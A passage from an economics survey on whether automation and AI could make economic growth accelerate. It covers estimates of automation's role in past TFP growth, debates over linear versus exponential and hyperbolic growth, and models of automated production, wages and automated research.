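Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving at their actual pace but had never taken over any task that people still performed in 1950. When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's estimate. Without further automation, machines would have become extremely good at an ever less important part of the economy, and capital's share of income would have dropped to almost zero.

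The table gives this lower bound for several sectors and three values of σ. A figure above 100% means that TFP would have fallen.

| Sector and year in which automation stops | Actual TFP growth, % a year | Growth lost, σ = 0.1 | Growth lost, σ = 0.3 | Growth lost, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.2 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 3.3 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 1.7 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
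| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.7 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software, 1987 | 1.8 | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Computers, 1987 | 12.8 | 14% | 20% | 30% |

The 87% estimate is much less certain than it looks. No statistical agency records how many tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and other kinds of progress could explain nearly all of TFP growth. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly if there had been fewer uses for them. The estimates have also changed between versions. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the advantage of machines at 5 points or more, and a summary of their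 February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.

Even by the lower estimates, automation accounts for a large part of the 2% trend. A forecaster who expects AI to continue automation at its past pace therefore has no reason to add its effect to the trend, which already includes it. This reasoning would not hold if the pace increased, because in these models the two effects on the capital share need not keep cancelling each other out.

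### Philippon's case for additive growth

Philippon finds that TFP has grown by constant amounts, rather than at the steady percentage rate assumed so far. His evidence goes beyond the postwar American trend described in the first section. He used a dataset by Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat that covers 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and checked the American results against a separate series for the business sector by the economist John Fernald.

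In his main test, Philippon projected TFP ten years ahead from each year, estimating the current trend from earlier data alone, as a real forecaster would have to. His trend estimates were about as sensitive to recent years as a 20-year moving average. The linear projection added a constant amount each year, and the exponential one added a constant percentage. For the United States, the typical error was 8.6% of the average level of TFP for the linear projection and 10.7% for the exponential one. Over 20 years, the errors were 14.5% and 20.9%. The linear projection did better in all 23 countries. It also fitted Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 and exponential forecasts greatly overshot.

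The linear model also better predicted output per hour, which curves upwards even when TFP follows a straight line. Philippon found that the model's forecast, based on data for 1947 to 1983, matched the following decades, while a constant-rate forecast ended up too high.

In Philippon's interpretation, new ideas add to existing knowledge without multiplying it. A better microscope may help researchers find new molecules, but exponential growth would require those molecules to help build better microscopes, and so on without end. He finds such a loop in services almost impossible to imagine "short of a true AI revolution". If the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier, exponential growth would have made output per hour today twice as high, which he thinks is implausible. In the linear model, GDP would be only about 15% higher.

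The thought experiment is a good argument against models with β = 0, where a temporary boost to research raises technology by the same percentage forever, but a weaker one against exponential growth in general. When β is positive and research effort keeps growing, the percentage gain from an early boost fades, so growth can be exponential without Philippon's implausible result. The linear model corresponds to β = 1 with constant research effort. Since research effort has grown, β would have to be above 1 for TFP to follow a straight line. Philippon accepts that his model doesn't solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

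A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Report likelihood ratios*, challenged the statistics. It found that the American data since 1954 were about 50 times more probable under linear growth than under exponential growth. But yearly TFP growth rates have become less volatile over time. A linear model reproduces this because swings of constant size become smaller relative to a rising level, whereas a standard exponential model does not. Once both models allowed volatility to change, the ratio dropped to 1.56, which would raise an undecided person's belief in linear growth to only 61%.

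In their 2026 retest, Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, partly answered this objection. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% probability, but by 2022 the data had moved almost all of the probability to the linear model. The result held when they allowed the volatility in both models to change at three dates. The two sets of results are compatible because the retest judged the models by ten-year forecasts, where the curves differ more than they do from one year to the next. The team also found that professional forecasters' ten-year predictions since 1992 fit the linear model better, which suggests that forecasters have been lowering their predicted percentage growth rates as the level rises.

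The linear model fits less well over longer periods. Philippon finds one break in the American series, around 1933, which he links to the spread of electricity. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, the yearly gain rose from 0.017 to 0.057. Extending the earlier straight line from 1933 would have underestimated trend TFP 40 years later by about 40%, compared with about 27% for a constant-rate forecast. British data require further breaks around 1650 and 1830. In *Report likelihood ratios*, an exponential model with breaks in the same years fitted the British series far better than a linear one, though its author warned that a fitting error might explain the size of the advantage. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* asks why computers caused no break if electricity did.

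Philippon proposes a hybrid model in which total factor productivity (TFP) grows linearly within an era, for decades at a time, but the economy has a 0.5 to 1% chance each year of entering a new era. The yearly gain in the new era depends on the level of TFP already reached, so some of the compounding that exponential models assume occurs when eras change.

Even without a new era, a budget office's projections differ greatly depending on whether TFP is assumed to grow by a constant percentage or a constant amount. Philippon projects that American GDP in 2060, with a constant population, would be 2.0 times its 2020 level if TFP grew at its average percentage rate, but 1.59 times if it grew by its average yearly amount. Over 75 years, the same linear trend would multiply output per hour by about 2.2. The Social Security Trustees' central projection is 3.4 and their pessimistic one is 2.7, so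 Philippon's trend is below even their pessimistic projection, although his figures are for the business sector and theirs are for the total economy. But his odds of a new era imply a 31 to 53% chance of at least one break within those 75 years. If that break were as large relative to the level of TFP as the break of the 1930s, TFP growth would jump from about 0.9% a year to more than 3%.

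## Accelerating growth in the longer historical record

Growth looks steady only in records that begin in the nineteenth century. According to Davidson, world output first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3% in 1400 and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. The growth rate took over six thousand years to rise tenfold, then about five hundred years to do so again. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

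These rates are for total output, which rises with both population and output per person. For most of history, population growth accounted for most of the increase. The record is therefore relevant to a budget office's projections of output per hour only if whatever caused the acceleration could also operate in a modern economy.

### The loop from people to ideas and back

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed the best-known explanation. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. In the model, output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

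Y = A p^(1−γ)

Here γ is land's share of output. Dividing by p gives income per person, A / p^γ, which falls as population rises because each person has less land to work. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore keeps returning to that level, and population settles where p^γ is proportional to A. In growth rates,

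growth of p = growth of A / γ

If land's share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the same standard of living.

The loop also needs a link from people to technology. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Once someone has invented a better plough, everyone can copy the design without using it up. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many improvements, and each improvement benefits the whole population. The growth rate of A is then θp, where θ measures how inventive each person is, and so

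growth of p = (θ/γ) × p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, as in the equation from the first section with a feedback exponent of ε = 1.

The feedback weakens if ideas get harder to find. With the idea production function from the previous section, and the whole population as research effort, the exponent becomes

ε = λ − γβ

The difficulty of finding ideas, β, is weighted by land's share, because a small gain in technology supports a much larger gain in the number of potential inventors. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a land share of 0.1 makes ε 0.7 and growth is still hyperbolic, while a land share of one third makes ε zero and growth exponential. Kremer uses both land shares as illustrations, the lower one for an economy with capital, so the theory allows growth to accelerate but does not guarantee it.

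Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which give growth rates for 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. The line gives growth rates of 0.09% a year in AD 1 and 0.22% in 1500, compared with 0.06% and 0.25% in the data. When Kremer estimated the exponent instead of assuming it, his estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4.

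Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in its growth rate, but that figure mostly reflects the last two centuries, when growth was much faster than before. It fell to 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight, though the slope barely changed.

Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated its own growth, with no role for population. To match the historical record, each doubling of technology would have had to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate showed no such increase.

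A separate test comes from geography. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations innovate faster, the larger regions should have been more advanced when contact resumed after 1500, and they were. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and other tools that mainland Australians had, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the odds of this ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120. However, Davidson points out that Eurasia may have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain part of the ranking without any effect from population.

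### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Kremer's regression implies that population would become infinite in 2023. At 0.52 percentage points of annual growth per billion people, the 1960 population of 3.0 billion would have been growing by 1.6% a year. If the growth rate then rose in proportion to population (ε = 1), population would become infinite 63 years later.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had found nearly the same date three decades earlier. They were electrical engineers, and they reasoned that most animals compete for food as their numbers rise, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might survive better. They fitted their hyperbola to 24 population estimates, the last of them for 1958:

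N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here τ is the number of years left until mid-November 2026. The curve differed from the estimates by about 7% on average, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The exact day, 13 November, was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020).

The table compares the formula with the population figures that Kremer used.

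| Year | Population in billions: formula | Actual | Growth over the previous decade, % a year: formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

For three decades, world population was larger than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the date. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, while the formula required it to keep rising. The formula's curve overtook the actual population in the mid-1990s, so anyone who checked only the population level would have learned about 25 years late that the acceleration had ended. The curve passed 8 billion in about 2004. On 13 November 2026, the actual population was a little over 8 billion and growing by less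 than 1% a year.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled total output instead of population and allowed for chance. In simplified form, the equation is

growth of Y = sY^ε + δ + random shocks

Here, s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ, which is negative, represents the loss of productive capacity over time. A shock has lasting effects, since a plague that delays one invention also delays the inventions that depend on it. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve.

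Roodman fitted the model to 36 estimates of world output, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He estimated ε at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so hyperbolic growth clearly fits the data better than exponential growth if these are the only two choices. Starting from output in 2019, the model's median date for output reaching infinity is 2047. Davidson reports that the model's median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043.

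The model fits the recent past badly. Since 1960, each observation of world output has been lower within its predicted range than the one before. The formula in the first section puts the date of infinite output 1/(εg₀) years ahead. Ignoring shocks, a date of 2047 would therefore require world output to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding the data up to 2019 moved it to 2047.

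The model also underestimates growth during the nineteenth century. A smooth hyperbola therefore misses both the speed of the Industrial Revolution and the steady growth that followed, the two features of modern growth that matter most for a projection.

Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In one simulation, where production uses up natural resources, the same feedback leads to a boom and then a collapse.

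### Hanson's growth eras

The same history can also be divided into a few eras, each with a constant growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits three exponential curves to world output since two million BC and estimates how sharp the transitions between them were.

| Era | Time for output to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
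| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

This model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbola. But it had eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola needs only two or three, so some of the better fit is due to the extra parameters alone. The change from hunting to farming was abrupt, probably because the two competed for land and labour. The change to industry was much more gradual.

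A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year, which the world economy has never achieved. Hanson explained this by arguing that the transition to industry was only half complete, so output was still doubling about every 15 years. If so, growth should have risen after 2000, but output took about 19 years to double. Hanson's alternative version, a sum of four exponentials, gives industry a 15-year doubling time, which is closer to what happened.

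If history consists of eras, a constant-rate projection works well until a new era begins and then fails badly. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* similarly argues that growth within the current era should be slower than under continuous acceleration, but that a new era might be much faster. Philippon's hybrid model also divides history into eras, with linear growth within each. Hanson assumed that the next jump would be as large as earlier ones and estimated that the economy would then double about every two weeks. He based this estimate on three past transitions, one of which is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human economies.

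Roodman notes that an endless series of eras like Hanson's, each much faster than the last, would lead to a singularity, as his own hyperbola does. The two models differ mainly in what they imply about the next few decades, since only the hyperbola requires the growth rate to be rising already.

### How reliable the early figures are

All these models depend on estimates for periods when nobody counted the world's population or measured its output. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also examined several archaeological datasets and found very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. A single transition to faster growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least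 as well as a hyperbolic trend.

The early acceleration in Kremer's data depends on an uncertain estimate of the world's population in AD 1. With his figure of 170 million, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million, those rates would have been 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth would have slowed. Kremer's own appendix includes an alternative estimate of 300 million, by the demographer John Durand.

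The output figures depend on even more assumptions. Roodman sets income per person at $400 a year in 10,000 BC and fills later gaps by assuming that income rose along with population. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson adapted, inferred early incomes from population growth, using a relationship observed mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Roodman found that this method produces a rise in income per person from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a fall from $467 to $453.

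Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they share sources. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) takes population figures from Kremer, and Kremer and Roodman both rely on the same historical atlas for most of the period before 1900. Kremer argues that the atlas's compilers thought population levelled off after each burst of invention, so their guesses were unlikely to create a smooth acceleration. Random errors would also tend to hide the relationship between population and growth.

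The oldest figures have little influence on the fitted curves. Kremer's slope is 0.54 without the data from before 200 BC, almost the same as with it. When Roodman multiplied or divided the earliest output estimates by 2.7, with smaller changes for later years, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This makes the calculations more trustworthy but does less to support the theory, because if recent centuries determine the curve, most of the evidence comes from the Industrial Revolution, which might have been a one-off.

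The better data after 1500 favour a gradual acceleration. In Kremer's figures, population grew 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, 0.45% in the late eighteenth, 0.83% in the early twentieth and 1.8% in the 1950s, with some setbacks along the way. One reader replied to Garfinkel that a few constant growth rates fit this period terribly. Davidson agrees that growth seems to have risen throughout the years from 1500 to 1900, but thinks a single slow transition could have produced the same pattern. Garfinkel mainly disputes the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (ε = 1). Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is well below that but still implies hyperbolic growth.

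Davidson concludes that the feedback loop between people and ideas probably played an important part in the acceleration, alongside structural changes around the Industrial Revolution. Even if growth rose in steps, ruling out another step would require explaining why the process had ended. For the near future, Davidson gives more weight to the steady growth since 1900, because those data are better and more recent. He gives the older record increasing weight over longer horizons. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

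### How the demographic transition broke the loop

Kremer's fuller model includes a reason for the acceleration to end. There is a limit to how fast population can grow, while technology improves faster and faster as the number of inventors rises. Eventually technology grows faster than population, and income rises above subsistence. At first, better-fed people have more surviving children. As incomes rise further, parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more, so families choose to have fewer children.

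Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Davidson dates it to around 1880 in the richest countries, where birth rates fell even as incomes rose. It later spread to most of the world, and Roodman cites United Nations figures in which births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Higher output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number. Research effort nevertheless kept growing, as the previous section described.

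This explains why a model fitted to ten thousand years of history overestimates growth since 1960. In Roodman's equation, output still increases all the inputs that produce it, including people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that a single theory, in which growth depends on the number of people producing ideas, can explain both the earlier acceleration and its later absence.

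Another possibility is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson compared the two explanations in several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas as hard to find as they actually were. Once population stopped responding, acceleration would have stopped even if ideas had been much easier to find. The formula for ε above supports the first result when land's share is 0.1, but not when it is one third.

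The timing also fits the explanation imperfectly. Birth rates in rich countries were falling by 1880, but world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. If ideas spread everywhere and every additional person is a potential inventor, the loop should have lasted several decades longer than it seems to have lasted in the leading economies. The explanation fits better if most research happened in the countries where birth rates fell first.

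Automation could restore the loop. If machines could do all the work of production and research, the supply of labour would again rise with output. Davidson therefore treats the long record as evidence about an economy with such machines, and thinks that without them growth is more likely to slow along with population growth.

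## How automating production raises the growth rate

Automation could raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. Suppose technology keeps improving at its usual pace and machines take over only the production of goods and services. An economy can increase its capital, unlike its labour, by investing part of its output. When better technology raises output, the economy can invest more, and the added capital raises output further. The more production depends on capital, the larger this further increase is.

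### The capital share as a multiplier

The standard way to show this uses the production function

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is TFP, K is capital and L is labour. In Zeira's model, where σ = 1, the exponent α is both the capital share of income and the share of tasks that machines perform. On a balanced growth path, where capital grows as fast as output, this function gives the formula from the section on official projections:

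growth of output per worker = TFP growth / (1 − α)

A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. If the saving rate stays the same, the capital stock eventually rises by 1% too, which adds another α% to output, where α is the capital share. Part of that extra output is invested in still more capital, so the total increase in output is 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) percent. With TFP growth of 1% a year, output per worker grows by about 1.5% a year if the capital share is 0.35, 2.5% if it is 0.6, and 10% if it is 0.9. Because automation raises the capital share, it has by far its largest effect on growth when few tasks remain for people.

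The economy takes a long time to reach these rates because it has to build the capital first. In the table, an economy with a constant workforce saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. It starts on the balanced path for a capital share of 0.35, and then the share suddenly rises.

| New capital share | Growth at first | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
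|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 10% |

When the share rises to 0.9, capital is still growing at its old rate of 1.5%, so output grows by 1% + 0.9 × 1.5%, or 2.4%. Higher output leads to more investment, but growth is still well below 10% after a century. The table leaves out any immediate jump in output from automation. Such a jump would make growth rise faster, as would more saving.

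The multiplier formula also depends on σ being 1. Aghion and colleagues consider σ below 1 the more natural case. In that case, a one-time increase in automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because the falling prices of machine-made goods bring the capital share back down.

### When machines do all the work

If machines perform every task, the function becomes Y = AK, as in the first section's example of a Type I explosion, with A now meaning output per unit of capital. An extra machine adds as much as the one before it, because other machines can do all the work that has to go with it. With constant A, a saving rate s and a depreciation rate δ, output grows at

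sA − δ

With a saving rate of 25%, output per unit of capital (A) of one third, and depreciation of 5%, growth is 3.3% a year. Doubling A more than triples growth, to 11.7%, because depreciation stays the same. If A instead improves by 1% a year, the growth rate keeps rising, from 4.3% at the start to 12.7% after about 70 years, when A has doubled, and 29.3% after another 70.

A growth rate of 3.3% is not extraordinary, so full automation would not by itself cause explosive growth. Forecasts of much faster growth assume more saving or more productive capital. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can perform every task people can. Once machines do everything, the simulated economy grows by 18% a year with no further technical progress. But its households respond to high returns on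 capital by saving 56% of output. With the same technology and a saving rate of 25%, growth would be only 2.5%.

Erdil and Besiroglu also hold technology constant, but start from the cost of a machine that can replace a worker. They estimate that computer hardware as powerful as a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as well as people use their brains, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year with a saving rate of about 20%. Output per unit of capital would be far above one third, since $15,000 of hardware would do work that costs several times that much a year in American wages. At $50,000 per AI worker, 30% growth would require a saving rate of 46% by the same formula. The calculation assumes that machines lose much less than 30% of their value each year, which is questionable for computers that firms replace every few years. Erdil and Besiroglu find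 that delays in investment lower the growth rate only slightly.

Saving might also fall as people became richer. Trammell and Korinek show that if A keeps rising, this could not stop the acceleration under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption. Falling saving could stop it only if people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

Rising wages eventually make robots worth buying, even if their price never falls. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a firm can spend its capital on equipment for workers or on robots that do everything a worker does. With a capital share of one third, robots become profitable once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. If a robot costs $1 million, that threshold is $500,000, and the figures Erdil and Besiroglu use for the United States imply about $420,000 of capital per worker.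 If such robots are possible at any fixed price, this argument makes full automation likely at some point, but it gives no reason to expect them soon.

Machines could drive fast growth even if they took over only the production of other machines. Suppose people still help to make consumer goods, with α = ⅓ and σ = 1 in that sector. If the number of machines grows by 11.7% a year, consumption grows by a third of that, or 3.9%, and workers keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek consider this possible but fragile, because it requires σ to be exactly 1.

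Land and natural resources would remain scarce in a fully automated economy. If they earn 5% of income and σ between them and everything else is 1, the capital share rises to 95%, and the multiplier formula applies again. TFP growth of 1% then gives long-run growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% at a capital share of one third. This scarcity stops growth from rising without limit, but it makes little difference for decades. In the example where A improves by 1% a year, growth after 50 years would be 7.7% with the scarcity and 9.7% without it.

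### Growth without complete automation

Growth can accelerate even if machines never fully replace people, provided the machines are good enough substitutes. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes an economy with two inputs, labour and rapidly improving "information capital". If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1, then as information capital gets cheaper, firms buy so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. As that share approaches 100%, production approaches Y = AK with a rising A, so the growth rate increases without limit. If σ is below 1, the share shrinks instead, and total output eventually grows only as fast as the labour force.

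In Nordhaus's simulation, the workforce is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth stays moderate for decades and then becomes explosive after about 70 years, passing 20% a year roughly when capital's share of income passes 80%. Slower progress in information capital would delay the explosion greatly. As an earlier section noted, σ between capital and labour has so far been no higher than 1, so the simulation describes a technology that would have to change how production works. (A later section covers Nordhaus's tests for signs of such a change.)

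The table compares these cases.

| How far machines have taken over production | What happens to the growth rate | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed part of the tasks, σ below 1 | Rises for a while, then returns to its old value | Level effect |
| A fixed part of the tasks, σ = 1 | Settles at TFP growth / (1 − α) | Faster exponential growth |
| All tasks, A constant | Settles at sA − δ | Exponential growth |
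| All tasks, A improving at a steady rate | Rises without limit but is finite at every date | Type I explosion |
| All tasks, A improving as output rises | Rises with the level of output | Hyperbolic growth, or Type II explosion |

### When production improves the machines

Growth can be hyperbolic only if higher output makes machines more productive. Research is the obvious way to do this, as the next section discusses, but production might do it too. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems learn from data and that ordinary work generates data. For example, each trip by a driverless car produces recordings that can improve later driving.

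In the model, each task adds to a stock of data D in proportion to its output. A machine's productivity at that task rises with D^η, where η is between 0 and 1, so each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and allows them to take over others once a machine costs less to use than a worker. Workers also generate data as they do a job, which gradually trains the machine that will replace them.

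If the amount of capital is fixed, this process is slow. The share of tasks that people perform eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is the time since the process began. Farboodi and colleagues set η to 0.2 in most of their illustrations. The share is then inversely proportional to the fourth root of t, so t must grow 16-fold for the share to halve.

Growth becomes hyperbolic when the economy can also accumulate capital. The simplest case has identical tasks, all of them automated, with a constant saving rate and no depreciation:

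Y = D^η K

dD/dt = Y

dK/dt = sY

Data and capital both increase in proportion to output, so K eventually becomes proportional to D. Output is then proportional to D^(1+η), and its growth rate is proportional to D^η, or equivalently to Y^(η/(1+η)). In the notation of the first section, the feedback exponent is

ε = η/(1 + η)

This is positive for any positive η, however quickly the returns to data diminish. The explosion requires both inputs to grow. If capital is fixed, growth slows as the returns to data diminish, and if data is fixed, the economy grows at a constant rate.

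The formula gives infinite output at a finite date, but that date could be far away. With η = 0.2, ε is only 1/6. If growth was 3.3% a year when full automation began, it would rise to 4.6% after 50 years, and output would become infinite after 180 years.

The model of Farboodi and colleagues requires machine productivity at every task to keep rising without limit as data accumulates, but unlike Nordhaus's, it does not require σ above 1 or steady technical progress from outside the model. They support this requirement with the finding that language models' errors fall predictably with more training data, but they call the step from fewer errors to higher economic productivity a substantial assumption. If productivity at each task had a ceiling, A would stop rising and growth would settle at a constant rate. The model also assumes that data never becomes obsolete and that every firm can use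 it for free.

Automation in the model can remain partial if tasks are very good substitutes (σ above 1/η, or 5 in the example). Capital may then flow to the tasks where machines already have the most data, leaving the rest to people. This does not happen if data from each task also helps with every other task, directly or through a chain of others. Even then, automation can be uneven. If software tasks mostly generate data useful for other software tasks, better learning within software can draw capital away from the rest of the economy and delay automation there.

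### The speed of partial automation

Growth depends on how fast automation proceeds as well as how far it goes, even if people always have some tasks left. When σ is below 1 and machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, output can grow at a constant rate of x/(1 − σ), as shown earlier for effective labour. With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives 2% growth, and doubling the pace gives 4%.

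This holds only while investment keeps up. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and its outcome determines wages. Suppose one unit of capital can replace one worker in any automated task. Labour is then scarcer than capital, and workers earn more than machines, only if

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The condition compares the capital available for each automated task with the labour available for each human one. If automation is so fast that the condition fails, some workers have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and their wages drop to what a machine earns.

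The next table applies Korinek and Suh's long-run results to the parameters of their simulations, with a constant workforce.

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth, % a year | Wage growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 9% | 18 | 18 |
| 12% | 18 | 12 |
| 15% | 18 | 6 |
| More than 18% | 18 | 0, after a fall |

In the simulations, faster automation raises output and wages equally until machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Beyond that, the economy cannot build capital fast enough, so output growth stops rising and wages fall behind output. These limits depend on the simulations' very high saving rate. With a saving rate of 25%, capital could grow by at most 2.5% a year in the long run, so wages would collapse if machines took over more than 2.5% of the remaining tasks each year.

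A burst of automation can also cause very fast growth for a time without changing the long-run rate, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out. Machines perform 61% of tasks at the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations. Raising this to 80% would slightly more than triple output once the capital stock had adjusted. At the usual pace of 1% of the remaining tasks a year, the change would take 67 years, and growth would average just under 2% a year. If it took ten years instead, output would grow by about 12% a year and then return to the old rate. But the capital stock would have to quadruple within the decade, so the gains would probably take longer.

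### What happens to wages

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five years, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. Wages end up at roughly 36% of their starting level in both cases. In another scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they start to recover around year nine, when the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

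Capital ends up with nearly all income in both Nordhaus's model and *Data-Driven Automation*, but wages keep growing only in Nordhaus's. With σ = 1.25, they grow 80% as fast as output (the ratio is 1/σ), and by year 80 of the simulation they are growing by 200% a year. Machines in his model are never perfect substitutes for people, so having more machines makes each worker more valuable. In *Data-Driven Automation*, wages level off even as output explodes, because the losses from machines taking over tasks eventually cancel the wage gains from better machines.

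Trammell and Korinek explain that, if doubling all inputs doubles output, adding machines of a given type cannot lower the average wage. But wages can fall when better robots lead firms to move capital out of the equipment that workers use. For partial automation, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. As long as the actual share is above that level, further automation raises wages while reducing labour's share of income.

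In the table's row for 12% automation a year, wages grow rapidly, but labour's share of income halves about every 12 years. Under fast automation, revenue for programmes that rely on a tax on earnings, such as Social Security, would therefore grow more slowly than output.

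## How automating research could make growth hyperbolic

The models of automated production mostly assumed that people would do the research, so technology kept improving at its usual pace. But machines might also do research. Better technology would then supply more research effort, which would improve technology further. AI companies already use their systems to help build the next ones, and Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of these companies' code.

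Feedback of this kind need not lead to acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies arguably have some. It defines "self-sustaining acceleration" more narrowly, as the case where AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This requires automated research effort to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find.

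### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function gives the growth rate of technology as θR^λ / A^β, where R is research effort. Suppose machines do all the research, and the amount they do is proportional to the level of technology, so R = kA for some constant k. Then

growth of A = θk^λ × A^(λ−β)

The feedback exponent ε is therefore λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if β is greater. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as a ratio, r = λ/β > 1.

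The proportionality is easiest to justify for running costs. If A measures how much AI work a given set of chips can do, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Ord traces this idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the improvement of computers. If the first doubling of computer speed took them two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so speed would become infinite after four years. In Solomonoff's example, λ is 1 and β is 0. If ideas get harder to find, the doubling time shrinks by less than half with each doubling, or grows.

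Software can also improve by becoming more capable instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord regards the running-cost version as a model of exploding labour, not exploding intelligence. He thinks it gives something of a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

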